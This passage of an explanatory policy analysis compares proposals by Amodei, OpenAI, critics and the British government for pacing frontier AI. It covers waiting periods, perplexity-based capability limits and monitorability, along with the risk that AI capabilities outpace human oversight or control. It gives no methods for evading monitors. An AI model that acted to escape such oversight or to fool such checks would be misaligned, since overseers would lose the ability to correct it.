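Zvi Mowshowitz supported most of this on his blog, thezvi, but doubted that the assessments and tests would have much effect. He argued that the leading companies already test their models before release, and that a company could write a reassuring risk report without learning anything. He pointed out that Anthropic had written one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy.

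The power to block a model would give the tests force, but officials would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. Lifland expects those decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. He still thinks the government should have the power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### What a waiting period would do

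Companies have used AI to help build AI for years. Anthropic's models have long written code for filtering data, for example, and Amodei sees no problem with that. But he thinks that full recursive self-improvement, at the other extreme, may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

His waiting period is meant to separate the two. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

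Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the current speed, and a newly finished model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the company can use the new model immediately, the next one takes 120 ÷ 1.5 = 80 days. If the company must wait 90 days before using it, the first 90 days of research happen at the old speed. The remaining 30 days of work take 20 days at the new speed, so the next model takes 110 days.

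In general, if the next model needs *L* days of research at the old speed, the new model speeds research up *s* times, and the wait is *w* days, then the gap between models in days is:

*w* + (*L* − *w*) / *s*

This holds as long as the wait is shorter than *L*. With *L* at 120 days, the gaps are:

| Waiting period | Research 1.5 times as fast | Research 4 times as fast | Research 10 times as fast |
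|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | about 85 days | about 41 days | about 25 days |
| 60 days | 100 days | 75 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 110 days | about 98 days | 93 days |

The wait matters most when AI is speeding up research a lot, because the gap can't be shorter than the wait, however fast the new model is. Without a wait, going from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold speed-up cuts the gap from 80 days to 12. With a 90-day wait, it cuts the gap only from 110 days to 93.

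This protection would weaken if the older models also became fast at building new ones. Suppose even the previous model could build the next one in 50 days. The company could then finish it before a 90-day wait was over, and the gap would be only 50 days. A longer wait would help by forcing the company to rely on an even older model. But the wait does not limit how much better each new model can be, so a company could respond by making fewer, larger improvements.

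The current speed-up seems modest. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. That estimate covers a year's progress, so a single new model probably speeds up research by less.

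Using a more detailed model, Lifland estimated that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with a lot of uncertainty. He generously assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. An agency could prevent this by adding up the improvements since the last model that completed its wait.

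### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also published their proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on two principles. First, there should be limits, which could rise over time, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Second, a company should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

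The requirement for safeguards closely resembles Amodei's pacing principle. The limit on capability relative to people goes further, because it would apply even to a system with no known faults. Altman and Brockman reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Amodei, by contrast, would let capability keep rising as long as safety kept up.

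Altman added on X that the limits could rise as people's own capabilities grow, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He did not say whether he meant people working alone or with the help of AI. The limits would hardly move if they were based on what people can do unaided, but if AI tools count, each new model would make people more capable and so raise the limits for the next one.

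### Measuring capability by perplexity

Altman and Brockman wanted to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is low if it usually gives the correct token a high probability.

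Suppose a model gives the correct token a 50 per cent chance the first time and 12.5 per cent the second. The product is 6.25 per cent, the same as if it had given the correct token 25 per cent both times. One divided by 0.25 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the correct token 50 per cent both times would have a perplexity of 2.

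OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured mainly on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The percentages below assume this is the natural logarithm, which is standard in this field.

| Log-perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to reason usefully in steps |
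| 0.76 | 47% | A recent model that began producing major results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in what the models can do. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score, as Pachocki concedes. Setting a limit at 0.70 would mean expecting something important beyond that score without knowing what.

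Perplexity has an advantage over most safety tests because a company can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit. Many tests for dangerous abilities give useful results only once the model can carry out complex tasks. Pachocki also acknowledges the measure's weaknesses.

Companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. For example, if one model treats a word as a single token with a 25 per cent chance, and another splits it into two tokens with a 50 per cent chance each, both give the whole word a 25 per cent chance. But the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2. Using an agreed test text and scoring per character could correct for the difference in tokens. A company could still make its model look weaker by training it on little text similar to the test.

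Perplexity also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki writes that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. It might also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the method that worried Mills's sources.

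No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of a model's avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.05 would remove half of the rest. Pachocki expects the smaller improvements near the lowest possible score to bring larger increases in intelligence, so the limits would need to be closer together as scores fell.

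PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, who said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. That objection matters less for Pachocki's purpose, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using the same chips more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect those gains, unlike a ceiling on computing power.

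### Who would decide and who would check

OpenAI wanted the conditions for crossing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. As one example of a suitable milestone, Pachocki suggested a successor to the monitors companies now rely on, which read a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone itself, how to measure it or who would verify it.

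| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Federal law for companies at or near the frontier | Standards shared by AI developers |
| Who sets the limits | A government agency | Developers at first, though "society must answer" how far AI should exceed people |
| Who verifies | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not named |
| After a breach | The government can block training, internal use or release | Not specified |

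Amodei's design is therefore much closer to a rule a government could enforce, though he had no bill, sponsor or committee for the waiting period. OpenAI's design is more like an opening offer to its rivals. Altman pointed out that companies had promised in September's White House accord to develop common standards, and he thought perplexity could be part of that discussion.

Publishing its scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because they help competitors see how far ahead or behind they are. OpenAI said that halting training and tests of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards. As in the two-company game, each company has more reason to hold back if it knows the others are doing the same.

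Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, and asked other companies to make the same commitment. But OpenAI named no one to decide when control was at risk, so the company would be judging itself.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, one of President Trump's advisers on technology, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025 he said the company was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) concluded instead that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark meant what they said. The rules could still favour Anthropic even if both men are sincere.

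In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), written after Amodei's September essay, Sacks challenged Amodei and Altman to slow down. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can set the pace there without anyone's permission, a change in competition law or a new regulator. He wrote that they already have a commercial reason to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and the companies could owe huge damages after a serious cyberattack.

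Sacks is right that no company needs permission to slow itself down, as Anthropic's later delay shows. But a slowdown that binds only the leaders would stop having an effect once the others caught up. Liability is limited too, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and after a disaster on that scale there may be nobody left to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for this kind of reason, while Sacks thinks liability makes a regulatory approval process unnecessary.

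The cost of compliance is a stronger objection. If testing and paperwork cost every company $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but a small company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

By contrast, the more a company's model speeds up research, the longer the waiting period would delay its next one. By the formula above, the delay is *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the leader's model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay its next model by 45 days. The same wait would delay a follower by 15 days if its model speeds up research only 1.2 times. This part of Amodei's plan would narrow the leader's advantage, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect that advantage.

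Critics also distrust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation work. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's associates would end up controlling all American AI development.

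Those ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gave specific evidence that others could dispute. But a company can replace an evaluator it hires, which gives any evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company. This is an argument for having the government choose evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. Hot Air's conclusion doesn't follow from Amodei's outline, because he allows government agencies to do the testing themselves.

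Anthropic's own lobbying gives critics a stronger argument. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and the department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, possibly including parts of SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed.

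An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change the language on state laws. Amodei's essay is much stricter on both points. Whether Anthropic now lobbies for the essay's version will be better evidence of what it wants than either text.

### Anthropic's delay and its share sale

Amodei presented two of Anthropic's measures, the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay of at least six weeks, as first steps towards his principles. The company wanted the extra weeks to improve its next model's alignment and protection against theft.

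Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either measure. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. But he does not say that anyone will check whether the company observes the wait, or keep a public log of which projects used the new model. Such a log would be fairly easy to create, because the company's computers can record each use, and embedded evaluators could inspect it. The evaluators would need full access, though, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the autumn.

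The delay was also probably not news, since the October share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, that delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft. Tech Trenches treats it as the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The two descriptions are consistent, although Amodei also cited improving alignment as a reason, gave the dates and promised to wait longer if the work was not finished by January.

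If the prospectus describes the same delay, it is evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay to look responsible after its shares began trading. But many headlines presented an old decision as a response to growing alarm.

The timing did not hurt the company. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic launches products so often that a warning on almost any date would be close to one.

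CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of flaws that models could pass on to their successors. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads self-improving AI as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to rivals without it. That plan can be consistent with asking for a legal speed limit, since a rule that binds every rival would not put Anthropic behind. This may also explain why the company set itself 14 days and asked Congress for 60 to 90.

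Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is plausible commercially, but Lifland estimates that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while pretraining waits. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. By the same method, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

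### Those who want a pause or a ban

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but doubted that a delay of a few months would make the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes. They still want a pause and a deal with China. If China were determined to race regardless, they would favor restarting development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

They prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would stop a model at a capability threshold until its safeguards caught up. Inspectors could count chips more easily than they could judge safeguards, but someone would have to lower the cap regularly as research methods improved.

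Amodei's main objection is that a pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. This is a good objection to a long American pause that China ignores, though Lifland's group plans to restart development in that case. It is weaker against a short pause used to open talks, because the United States might lose only part of its lead. Much depends on how many months of that lead a president would risk and whether companies could restart quickly.

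Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise would be much more useful if Anthropic stated a test, such as a particular result that would lead it to stop.

Casar's bill with Bernie Sanders would go further than any of these plans. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas Amodei and OpenAI would allow stronger systems once safeguards were good enough. A permanent ban makes most sense to people who doubt that safeguards will ever be reliable, or who think companies will pass any test that lets them continue. People who expect the safety problem to be solved would find the ban needlessly strict, because it would prohibit even safe systems.

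### A British plan for a global pact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was relying on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute believed capabilities could outpace human oversight but was still "highly uncertain".

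That warning is more cautious than most from inside the companies, and it comes from people who have tested the models and own no shares in the companies. It still isn't fully independent, because the institute depends on the companies for access.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on what he calls a Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails:

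- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these limits how fast AI may advance or how capable it may become. Countries could sign the compact without slowing AI development, which may make agreement easier. The first guardrail could still become a limit if governments took it literally, because nobody could then deploy a model that people were unable to monitor. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show how literally Britain means that guardrail.

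The timetable is slow. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the strongest model keeps losing its lead after about seven weeks, as it has since 2024, the lead will change about seven times before the summit. He conceded that the world could not wait that long. In the meantime, he has set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's help to companies and other countries.

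He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman. Their companies could adopt his guardrails voluntarily at any time. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would have to pass its own laws before it could penalise a company that ignored the compact.
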